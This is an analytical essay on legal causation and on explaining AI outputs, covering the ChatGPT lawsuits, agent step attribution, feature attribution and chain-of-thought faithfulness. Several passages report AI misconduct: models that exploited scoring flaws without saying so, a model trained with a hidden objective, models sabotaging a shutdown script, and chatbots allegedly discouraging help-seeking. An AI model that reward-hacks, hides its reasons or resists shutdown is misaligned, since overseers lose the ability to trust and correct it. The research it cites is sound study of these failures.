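The difference could also be due to chance. If the study had only 10,000 people in each group, 12 cases against 8 would be weak evidence of any effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two risks would run from about 0.6, which would mean the output reduces the risk, to about 3.7, which would mean it much more than doubles the risk.

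A less obvious assumption is that the output never prevents the harm. Suppose it saved 3 of the 8 people who would otherwise have suffered, perhaps by persuading them to get help. The other 5 suffer anyway, so the output must have caused the remaining 7 of the exposed group's 12 cases, and the probability of causation rises to 7/12, or 58%. The totals are the same as before, but the claim now passes. This is awkward for a company that defends its chatbot by pointing to the people it has helped, because the more people the chatbot saved, the more it must have harmed to produce the same total.

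The average may also fit the claimant badly. Divide each group of 10,000 into 2,000 people with a known earlier risk and 8,000 without:

| | Cases without the output | Cases with the output | Share attributable to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with earlier risk | 7 | 9 | 2/9, or 22% |
| 8,000 without earlier risk | 1 | 3 | 2/3, or 67% |
| All 10,000 | 8 | 12 | 4/12, or 33% |

The output added two cases to each subgroup, but a claimant with no earlier risk would meet the standard and one with a long history would not. Numbers this small would prove nothing in practice, but the example shows why both sides in a lawsuit will argue about the victim's history.

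The same calculation applies to the sentence in the system prompt. If the rate of harmful replies is 6% with the sentence and 1% without it, then under the same assumptions the probability that the sentence caused a given harmful reply is (6 − 1)/6, or 83%. If the reply then has a 55% probability of having caused the harm, each causal link is more likely than not. But if the two links are independent, the probability that both hold is only about 46%. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem. American judges usually instruct juries to decide each element of a claim separately, so a claimant could win even though the case as a whole is more likely false than true.

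All these calculations need a comparison, and choosing one is partly a legal matter because it depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that the hospital should never have bought the triage tool, the tool should be compared with a nurse working alone, who might also have chosen category 4. It should be compared with a better-trained tool if the complaint is that the software company should have trained it on more women.

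### The San Francisco suits

A large group of lawsuits against OpenAI now depends on whether ChatGPT's output caused harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, chat logs in the lawsuit showed that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, discouraged Raine from seeking mental health help and assisted with his plans. Other families also sued, and an order dated 3 February in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve cases together. Seven groups of plaintiffs had asked for this and OpenAI supported them, while the Raine family and one other plaintiff objected. The request covered eight cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product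 Liability Cases* (2026) lists five of them as claims over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

The families have chat logs that, unlike a car's data recorder, contain evidence of the user's state of mind. These users typed out their thoughts for months, and the logs include every reply. The most recent case is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT brought up existential ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy spoke of suicide, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

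If the transcripts confirm this, they prove what the chatbot wrote and in what order. A theme the boy took up only after the chatbot introduced it is better evidence of influence than one he arrived with. A count of words is weaker evidence, because a teenager already drawn to philosophy would also produce a high count.

The family relies on evidence from outside the chat to link the conversation to Habib's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation representing the family, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. That would put him in the lower-risk row of the table above, where the same added risk makes up a larger share of his total risk. There could still have been a hidden cause, though. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that 54% of the people who died by suicide in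 27 states in 2015 had no known mental health condition.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports how OpenAI answered the Raine claim in a November 2025 court filing. OpenAI wrote that Raine told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It argued that a full reading of the chats shows his death was "not caused by ChatGPT", and that if anything could count as a cause, it was Raine's own misuse of the product.

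His earlier risk is relevant but isn't a sufficient defence on its own. It makes it more likely that he would have died anyway, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made no difference, since outside influence can matter most to someone already at high risk. Under California's standard jury instructions, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct doesn't normally qualify if the same harm would have happened without it, so it still matters whether he would have died without the chatbot.

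The hundred referrals to help are similarly inconclusive. The chatbot could have undone their effect with a few other replies, or the referrals could have delayed a death that nothing would have prevented. OpenAI's claim about the full chat history is therefore stronger than any chat history could support. The messages can show that the danger began before Raine started using the chatbot, but not what he would have done if the replies had been different. The families' interpretation of the same messages has the same limitation.

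*OpenAI's Our approach to mental health-related litigation (2025)* makes a better point when it objects that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats that need more context. A few alarming replies from months of conversation don't show what came before or after them. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The argument that Raine misused the product raises the separate issue of legal, or proximate, causation. Even if the chatbot's replies were a but-for cause, a court may decide that a later free choice breaks the chain of causation. American courts have often treated suicide as such a choice. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide. If the wrong was merely negligent, the suicide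 counts as an independent act unless the person could not control the impulse. If courts apply this rule to chatbots, the families would need evidence about the state of mind of each person who died, some of which the transcripts may supply. The rule comes from disputes between people, and nobody yet knows how well it fits a company whose product talked with a child for months.

The families' broader theory may make causation easier to argue but harder to measure. In their petition, filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's order, they blame features of ChatGPT's design: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels, and constant availability. On that theory, the relevant output is the whole relationship, so no single reply has to be decisive. The proper comparison is with a version of ChatGPT that lacked these features. OpenAI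 is best placed to make that comparison, for instance by studying users who had different versions at the same time. The families expect the parties to exchange terabytes of stored data.

One set of conversations can also raise two separate questions of causation. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that, according to one of the resulting lawsuits, ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate is suing in the state court and Soelberg's in a federal court. OpenAI wanted the federal case to wait for the state one. As Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains, the judge refused in April 2026, doubting that the state case would resolve everything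 in the federal one. The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to the suicide. A jury could accept the first and reject the second on identical transcripts. (Whether OpenAI had any warning that a user was violent bears on fault, not on cause.)

None of these cases has reached a verdict. The February order paused them until a trial judge took over, and in August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, Focal News reports, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. There was still no ruling on causation and no trial date.

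Plaintiffs in some newer suits may not have to prove causation, which is the hardest part. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state that sues over deceptive claims usually doesn't have to prove that the claims caused a particular person's death.

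### Which step of an agent's work made the difference

An agent gets from input to output through a chain of steps, each feeding into the next. When the result is harmful, investigators want to know which step caused the harm, because different companies may have supplied the document store, the model and the tool.

The natural test is to go back to one step, let the agent choose again, and see how the outcome changes. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that this can go badly wrong even in a toy example whose causes are known in advance. The example has four steps, numbered from 0, and each produces a 0 or a 1:

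- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1, the retrieval, is a coin flip that matters. One can think of it as fetching a document that favours approval (1) or refusal (0).
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, the tool call, copies step 1 nine times out of ten and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the run under investigation, the steps came out as 0, 1, 1, 1, so the outcome was 1.

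One way to measure a step's effect is to redo that step and rerun everything after it. If the investigator redoes the retrieval, it comes out as 0 half the time, so the outcome averages 0.5. The actual outcome was 1, so the retrieval's effect is −0.50. That seems right, but step 0 also scores −0.50, even though it affects nothing, because redoing it gives the later retrieval a fresh coin flip too. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every possible run of this chain, so more replays won't tell the two steps apart.

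Alternatively, the investigator can redo one step while every later step reuses its random draw from the original run. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. If the investigator redoes step 0, the retrieval gets its old draw and comes out as 1 again, nothing else changes, and the effect is exactly 0. If the investigator redoes the retrieval, it comes out as 0 half the time, and then the tool call copies the 0 and the outcome falls to 0. The average outcome is 0.5 and the effect is −0.50, which shows that the retrieval was the decisive step.

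| Step | Role | Effect if later steps happen afresh | Effect if later steps reuse their draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Affects nothing | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | Affects nothing | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

This better measure misses the decisive step, the retrieval, on about one run in ten. On those runs, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. If the investigator redoes the retrieval and reuses the tool call's draw, the tool call flips whenever the retrieval flips. One of them is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is always 0.5, and the measure gives the retrieval an effect of exactly zero, the same as the steps that do nothing.

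Halpern and Pearl's approach avoids this problem. If the investigator holds the tool call at its actual value and changes only the retrieval, the outcome moves by 0.25 on average. Mahale calls this the direct effect and recommends measuring it as well. The measured effect is exactly zero only when the two steps have equal weight in the outcome, a worst case that Mahale chose deliberately. With weights of 0.6 for the retrieval and 0.4 for the tool call, the measured effect on those runs would be 0.1 in size, still a third of the direct effect of 0.3.

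A measured effect of zero also doesn't prove that a step was harmless if the step always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Rerunning it changes nothing, so every measured effect is zero, however much damage the choice did. Ordinary software inside an agent often behaves like this. An investigator would have to force a different action to learn whether the choice mattered.

Measures that work as designed can also disagree because they answer different questions. Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a rule that picks the last step at which the outcome was still open. When Mahale applied that rule to 60 runs of the toy chain, it picked the tool call every time, because the result became fixed there. The method of common random numbers, which picks the step that made the difference, chose the retrieval on 52 of them. If one company supplied the document store and another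 the tool, an expert witness could point to either company by choosing the method, so a court should ask which question the expert answered.

Mahale tested these measures only on small artificial chains. Mahale fully planned an experiment to compare them with the records of a live system, but had no such system to run it on. Real agents will also be harder to replay. The method needs the original random draws, which Mahale would require providers to log, and even those may not be enough. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times with its random sampling switched off and still gave 80 different answers, because the computation varied slightly with how busy the server was. With software that removed this variation, all 1,000 answers were the same.

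Most studies of agent failures don't use replay but instead have a language model read the log and identify the agent at fault. The standard benchmark for this is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition is a but-for test, though the annotators applied it by judgement.

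In the original paper, the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, while the best score for naming the exact step was 14.2%. Giving the model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, and going through the log step by step worked better for finding the error. Mahale does not rely on the headline accuracy because it averages four different test conditions.

Later methods did better. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method* (2025), Ma and colleagues reported up to 36.2% accuracy for the exact step, working from saved logs without rerunning the agent. For *AgenTracer* (2025), Guibin Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on successful runs they had made fail by planting errors, and on failed runs that succeeded once a step was corrected. The model beat much larger general-purpose models of the time by up to 18 percentage points.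 Today's systems may well do much better, since these scores are over a year old and the underlying models have improved greatly. A higher score would still measure only agreement with the annotators about which step to correct. To confirm that the correction would have prevented the failure, somebody has to make it and run the agent again.

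## Explanations of why the system produced its output

An investigator who can rerun a system can change one input at a time and see what happens. Most people harmed by an AI system's output can't do that. They have to rely on an explanation, often one from the company they are complaining about. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argued that explanations could still do a lot for them. This group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists looked at when American law makes people explain their decisions. They concluded that a useful explanation answers at least one of these questions:

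- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

A list of the main factors in a decision may show that a lender used something it shouldn't have, such as race. Asking what would have changed the decision helps when information has both proper and improper uses. Comparing cases tests consistency. A bank may refuse people for low income, but it should not then approve a similar applicant with the same income.

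People can answer these questions without following the computation inside the model, just as they can get an explanation from a person without following the signals between neurons. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, one can change the race on the application and compare the results. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore thought that companies could usually explain their systems' decisions without revealing trade secrets, but would need to store the data from each decision and know in advance which concepts people would ask about. A lender that never recorded its applicants' ages cannot easily tell whether their shopping habits served as a stand-in for age.

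The alternative is to judge a system by its overall record. If a triage tool ranks 5% of patients too low, a hospital should know that before buying it. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that such figures cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. The woman with the aching jaw might be among the 5% because her symptoms would have misled any competent assessor. The tool might also have given chest pain too much weight, or code between the form and the model might have altered an entry. The error rate is the same in every case, though a different party may be at fault. (Group statistics can help to show that an output caused a harm, but they do not explain the output.)

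### Four kinds of explanation

The table gives an invented example of each kind, supposing that the triage tool is a language model.

| Kind of explanation | Example from the triage case | What it takes to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "With chest pain entered, she would have been in category 2" | Permission to run the tool on altered inputs |
| Feature attribution | "Normal blood pressure contributed most to the low ranking" | Altered inputs or the model's internals, and usually another case to compare hers with |
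| Stated reasons | A paragraph from the tool on why her symptoms seemed mild | Only the text |
| Evidence from internals | A measurement suggesting that the model treated her symptoms as muscle pain | The weights, the exact input and a way to interpret the activations |

Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the system can change the input and look at the result. But a single decision can have many of them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) used a common type of model on a standard dataset of German loan applicants, with 20 features per person, and found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. A bank might tell someone that they would have got the loan with a higher income, when asking for a smaller loan would also have worked. Both statements would be true,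 and the model doesn't determine which one the bank should mention.

### Compared with what?

A feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Suppose a lender's risk score adds 3 points for each missed payment and 2 for each credit card. An applicant with 4 missed payments (*a*) and 9 cards (*b*) scores

3*a* + 2*b* = 3 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 30

Working out how much each factor contributed to the score requires a baseline, which is another case to compare this one with. A factor's contribution is the number of points by which it moves the score away from the baseline's score.

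| Baseline (*a*, *b*) | Baseline's score | Credit to missed payments | Credit to cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| (1, 8) | 19 | 9 | 2 |

The applicant scores badly mainly because of the cards when compared with someone who has a blank record, but mainly because of the missed payments when compared with someone who has one missed payment and eight cards. Both rows use the same formula and the same applicant, and the arithmetic in both is correct.

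*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, does not count this as a defect, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. The result misleads only if someone leaves out the baseline or presents the answer as the only one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that credits that add up exactly account for the chosen comparison but do not establish that the comparison was appropriate.

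The triage tool's explanation, "Main factors: normal blood pressure, no chest pain," omits the baseline the patient was compared with. If the baseline was a typical patient in the waiting room, whose blood pressure is also normal, then normal blood pressure should have counted for little or nothing. The explanation makes more sense if the baseline was somebody visibly ill. A forum that wants to use the explanation should find out which baseline the software company chose.

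In most models, unlike this score, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A common solution is the Shapley value, from game theory. It swaps the applicant's values into the baseline case one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. The loan applicant described earlier had a low income and high debt, each of which was enough for a refusal. Suppose the baseline is an approved applicant with neither problem. Whichever factor is swapped in first produces the refusal and the other adds nothing, so on average each gets half the credit. This is more sensible than the but-for test's result that neither mattered. The number of combinations to run doubles with each added factor, so six factors require 64.

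Even a careful attribution describes the model, not the world. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that interpret attributions as causal effects, though no standard method justifies this without strong extra assumptions. The absence of chest pain may be the main reason for the woman's ranking, but a cardiologist would learn nothing about her heart from knowing that.

### Methods that disagree

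Two of the most widely used attribution methods are SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and LIME, which runs the model on altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

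Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to a neural network that used only seven factors to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the factors in broadly opposite order for several defendants. The methods disagreed even more on news articles, where every word is a factor, but SHAP and LIME agreed closely about photographs. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

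The order of the factors can matter a good deal to the person affected. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors for the model as a whole. But LIME's top factor, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons and, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes, may not omit any of them. A lender that listed only the top few factors could give an applicant different reasons depending on the method it used. Grouping the factors causes a similar problem. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that a bad result for a group of credit-card factors does not show whether the applicant owed too much or had too low a limit.

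Some of this disagreement is harmless. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with different baselines compute different quantities, so their results should not be expected to agree. They advise checking that both methods explain the same output with the same baseline, and that both ran for long enough, before concluding that they conflict. An expert witness could make these checks in an afternoon, and they would probably resolve many apparent contradictions, but they would not establish which baseline a court should use.

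### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues think that in most situations where the law calls for explanations, the person giving one is free to choose the method and has a reason to choose badly. The discussion so far has assumed no such reason. They distinguish cooperative contexts, such as a developer looking for bugs, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering an applicant who suspects discrimination. The applicant can use an explanation to contest the decision only if the explanation is true, whereas the bank would prefer one that nobody can contest.

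Their argument depends on the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, even for an expert who can see all of it. If several explanations are equally defensible, the bank can pick the one that suits it, and no examiner can prove the choice wrong. They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person and got four markedly different charts. In another test, they trained a model that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on random labels, from which it could learn nothing about tumours. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately arrange explanations to mislead.

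Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the company's explanations. Checking them requires permission to query the system, and an examiner with that permission can run their own tests on the system instead.

This criticism is convincing about attributions, but less so about explanations in general. "How much did each factor contribute?" has many defensible answers, but "Would the tool have chosen category 2 if the nurse had entered chest pain?" has only one, provided that the tool always gives the same answer to the same input. The company can still choose which of many true counterfactuals to report, unless the patient's lawyer or the court chooses the question. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to the second question on Doshi-Velez and colleagues' list, as long as someone other than the company asks it and can check the answer.

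A cooperative context can also become adversarial. Bordt and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as largely cooperative, and while the woman was waiting, the software company had good reason to help the nurse understand the ranking. After the woman collapsed, the company had reason to defend itself. An explanation that the tool displayed while she was waiting is therefore better evidence than one the company prepares after a complaint, although the company chose the explanation method in both cases.

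Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove that someone who receives a single decision from software, along with an explanation, can never tell from these alone that the stated reason is false. They compare the software to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells one man that the club doesn't allow white shoes. The man can confirm that he is wearing white shoes and was turned away, but not that the bouncer would turn away everybody in white shoes.

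Two cases can be enough. If someone else in white shoes gets in, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that whenever a system secretly relies on a forbidden factor, there must be a pair of people who are alike in every permitted respect but get different decisions. The hard part is finding the pair. They trained 30 small neural networks on the German loan data and gave applicants other people's values for employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status. Changing all four altered 4.25% of the decisions. Changing sex and marital status alone altered 0.27%. They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an inconsistency. (The formula used earlier for replays gives 107 and 1,704, which makes little practical difference to a refused applicant, who has one decision.)

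The proof assumes that the explanation states a rule, such as "no white shoes", but many real explanations do not. For example, "Main factors: normal blood pressure, no chest pain" does not imply that every patient with those features belongs in category 4, so a similar patient in category 2 would not contradict it. Vague explanations are harder to contradict than precise ones, so a forum has reason to insist on precision.

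### Ways to check an explanation

Recipients could respond to the bouncer problem by pooling what they have received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data this would take. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model's decisions for everyone sufficiently similar to the recipient. (LIME fits this description, but SHAP does not.) To test the rule, an auditor needs several people within the same region of similarity, and the smaller the region, the more people's data the auditor has to collect to find them.

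The number grows quickly as features are added. Suppose "similar" means being among the closest tenth of the population on each of ten unrelated features. Only one person in ten billion would qualify, and there are about eight billion people alive. Real features overlap, so more people would qualify, but real systems often use far more than ten. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in complex cases a group of users cannot carry out the test, which needs an outside auditor with more access to the model. Even a rule that passes the test could mislead in some other way.

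Another reply is to make the company commit to its model in advance. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights before anyone applies. The bank can also commit to the settings of the explanation method. With each decision, the bank supplies a proof that the explanation came from that model and that method. The applicant can verify the proof without learning the weights. In tests on small neural networks and another simple type of model, a proof took up to a minute and a half to generate and 0.12 seconds to check.

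This would stop a bank from switching models or adjusting its method to suit an awkward complaint. It would also give an investigator part of the version attestation that is usually missing. But the bank could still have committed to a method that makes it look good, and the proof would confirm only that it followed that method. The scheme would be more useful if a regulator chose the method and the baseline. It is also far from working for large language models, for which Sarpong and Commey consider attribution itself an open problem.

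### Reasons in the model's own words

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which is convenient for a court, but it produces those sentences in the same way as the rest of its text. Researchers can test whether the stated reasons reflect what drove the answer by adding something to the prompt that changes it. Because they know what caused the change, they can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

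In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's opinion, and others were not, such as an answer that the prompt described as improperly obtained. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and R1's 39%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

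Silence about a factor is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a hint did or did not drive an answer, and that a model mentions such a hint 25% of the time when it did and never when it did not. If the reasoning leaves the hint out, the probability that it drove the answer falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

Under the same assumptions, a mention of the hint would show that it affected the output. In practice, a model can also mention something that made no difference, so an investigator should still remove the hint and run the prompt again.

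Planted hints are artificial, and other tests gave better results. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Some models tended to answer yes to both or no to both, and gave plausible reasons for each answer. This pattern occurred in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The evaluation group METR made the hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and found that the reasoning then almost always revealed them. Written reasoning is probably most trustworthy when the model could not have reached its answer without it. All these models are well behind today's, so the percentages should not be applied to a current system.

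The reasons a model states also depend on who has configured it. Nguyen and colleagues, who treat such reasons as an account that a forum can examine, tested this on three fairly small open models. They fine-tuned one version of each on everyday moral rules about fairness and cheating, and another on the same rules reversed to favour self-interest. They then posed 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that favouritism had decided a promotion, with system prompts that encouraged honesty, discouraged it or did neither. Two researchers sorted samples of the replies by type of justification, without knowing which version had written each one.

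With no special prompt, the original version of the LLaMA model cited safety rules in 40% of its justifications and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the reversed rules, 85% of its justifications appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. The original version also reached 85% when given the prompt that pushed against honesty. With the prompt that pushed towards honesty, every version cited moral principles in all of its justifications. Each figure is based on only 20 replies, so 85% means 17 of them. The other models moved in the same direction, although Qwen still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time after the reversed training.

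The two 85% figures pose a problem for an investigator because one resulted from the model's training and the other from the system prompt, which different companies may have been responsible for. Selfish reasons in a transcript may make the software look blameworthy, but they do not show which company caused them. Reading the system prompt and rerunning the model without it would help. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the stated reasons drove the models' choices.

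They did find that the versions trained on the reversed rules tended to give especially explicit and consistent justifications, which they worry people will find hard to challenge. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of how people use such explanations, gives this worry some support. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. When they found a reasoning trace unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, which helped them because most of those answers were wrong. A fluent rationale may likewise make a judge or juror worse at spotting a wrong answer.

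### Looking inside the model

Researchers can check a model's stated reasons against evidence from its internals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers found two parallel processes in its internals, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit.

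The same researchers studied a case in which the model began to answer a disguised request for dangerous instructions when it should have refused. Their tracing suggested that the model did not put the pieces of the request together until it had written out the dangerous word. It then finished the sentence before refusing, apparently because it strongly tends to keep its sentences grammatical. The researchers checked this account by altering the relevant internal activity, which changed the output. A finding like this is evidence that the failure came from the developer's safety training rather than from anything the deployer did. But the method works on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

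Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a more demanding trial for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal within the three days allowed. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. This is good evidence that access matters but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data, and a real investigator would not know there was something to find.

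Investigators can sometimes explain an output without examining the model's internals. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, which many readers took as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish its assigned task. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the sabotage stopped. Anyone with the original prompt and black-box access to the model could have run the same test.

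## The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the triage tool's explanation is complete and faithful. The tool put the woman in category 4 because she had normal blood pressure and no chest pain, and it would have put her in category 2 if she had had chest pain. Her lawyer still cannot say whether the tool should work that way. A triage tool should look for chest pain because it is the most common symptom of a heart attack. But women are more likely than men to have a heart attack without it, so a tool that relies on it heavily will miss some women's heart attacks.

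Suppose also that the software company had tried a version that gave chest pain less weight. For every 10,000 patients, that version caught three more heart attacks but moved 400 more people into category 2, where the sickest patients then waited longer. Keeping the original might have been reasonable. That choice would be much harder to defend if the company had never tried anything else, or had never tested the tool on women. The nurse's screen would show the same explanation in each case.

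### From the rule to a judgement of the rule

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, make a general argument of this kind. One can set it out in six steps:

1. A complete explanation of a model states the rule by which it turns inputs into outputs.
2. To judge whether a decision was justified, one must judge whether that was a good rule to use.
3. The rule alone doesn't settle this, so people fall back on their intuition about whether it makes sense.
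4. Intuition can identify rules that are obviously good or bad, but it is little help with strange ones. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have guessed.
5. In the strange cases, one must ask why the developers ended up with this rule, including what they wanted, what constrained them and what else they considered.
6. The model does not contain the answers, which have to come from the developers' records and testimony.

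A well-known medical example shows how intuition can expose a problem with a model. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications of pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma had gone to hospital earlier and received faster, more focused treatment. Any doctor could see that it would be dangerous to treat patients with asthma as low-risk. But Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert might not have known what to make of it.

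People can also accept an explanation too easily because it seems intuitive. Another model, which told wolves from huskies, turned out to rely on whether there was snow in the photograph. Selbst and Barocas remembered this finding as they wrote, but they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up, and both versions sounded convincing.

To show what records could add, they imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses Black applicants more often than others. The applicants sue, and their lawyer asks an engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. The engineer can say only that the two are connected in the data. If the law required an intuitive link, the lender would lose. But the records might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data and found that including it narrowed the racial gap. That would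 be a reason for using the data, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

The records should also cover what happens after the model produces its output. One lender might automatically refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while a credit union might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people who would accept an unfairly high interest rate, and anyone could see what is wrong with that without studying the model.

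The fifth step needs more support, because the reason someone chose a rule may not justify it. Developers can pick a good rule for bad reasons, or a harmful one after careful thought. Records of the alternatives help show whether a rule was justified, since it is hard to defend if a better one was available at the same cost. Records of motives and precautions are more relevant to whether anyone is to blame. The company writes these records itself, although a test report written before the harm would be harder to tailor than an explanation written after it. Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will be hard to judge even with good documentation.

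### Why publishing the code doesn't settle it

One alternative to relying on the company's account is to make it publish its code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Publishing a program's code isn't enough to show how a decision was made, partly because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from reading its code. With machine learning, the code may reveal only how the system learns, not the rule it learned from its data. Published code also doesn't prove that anyone used it in a particular case, or used it honestly. An official could run a lottery program repeatedly until a friend won, and the winning run would follow the code exactly.

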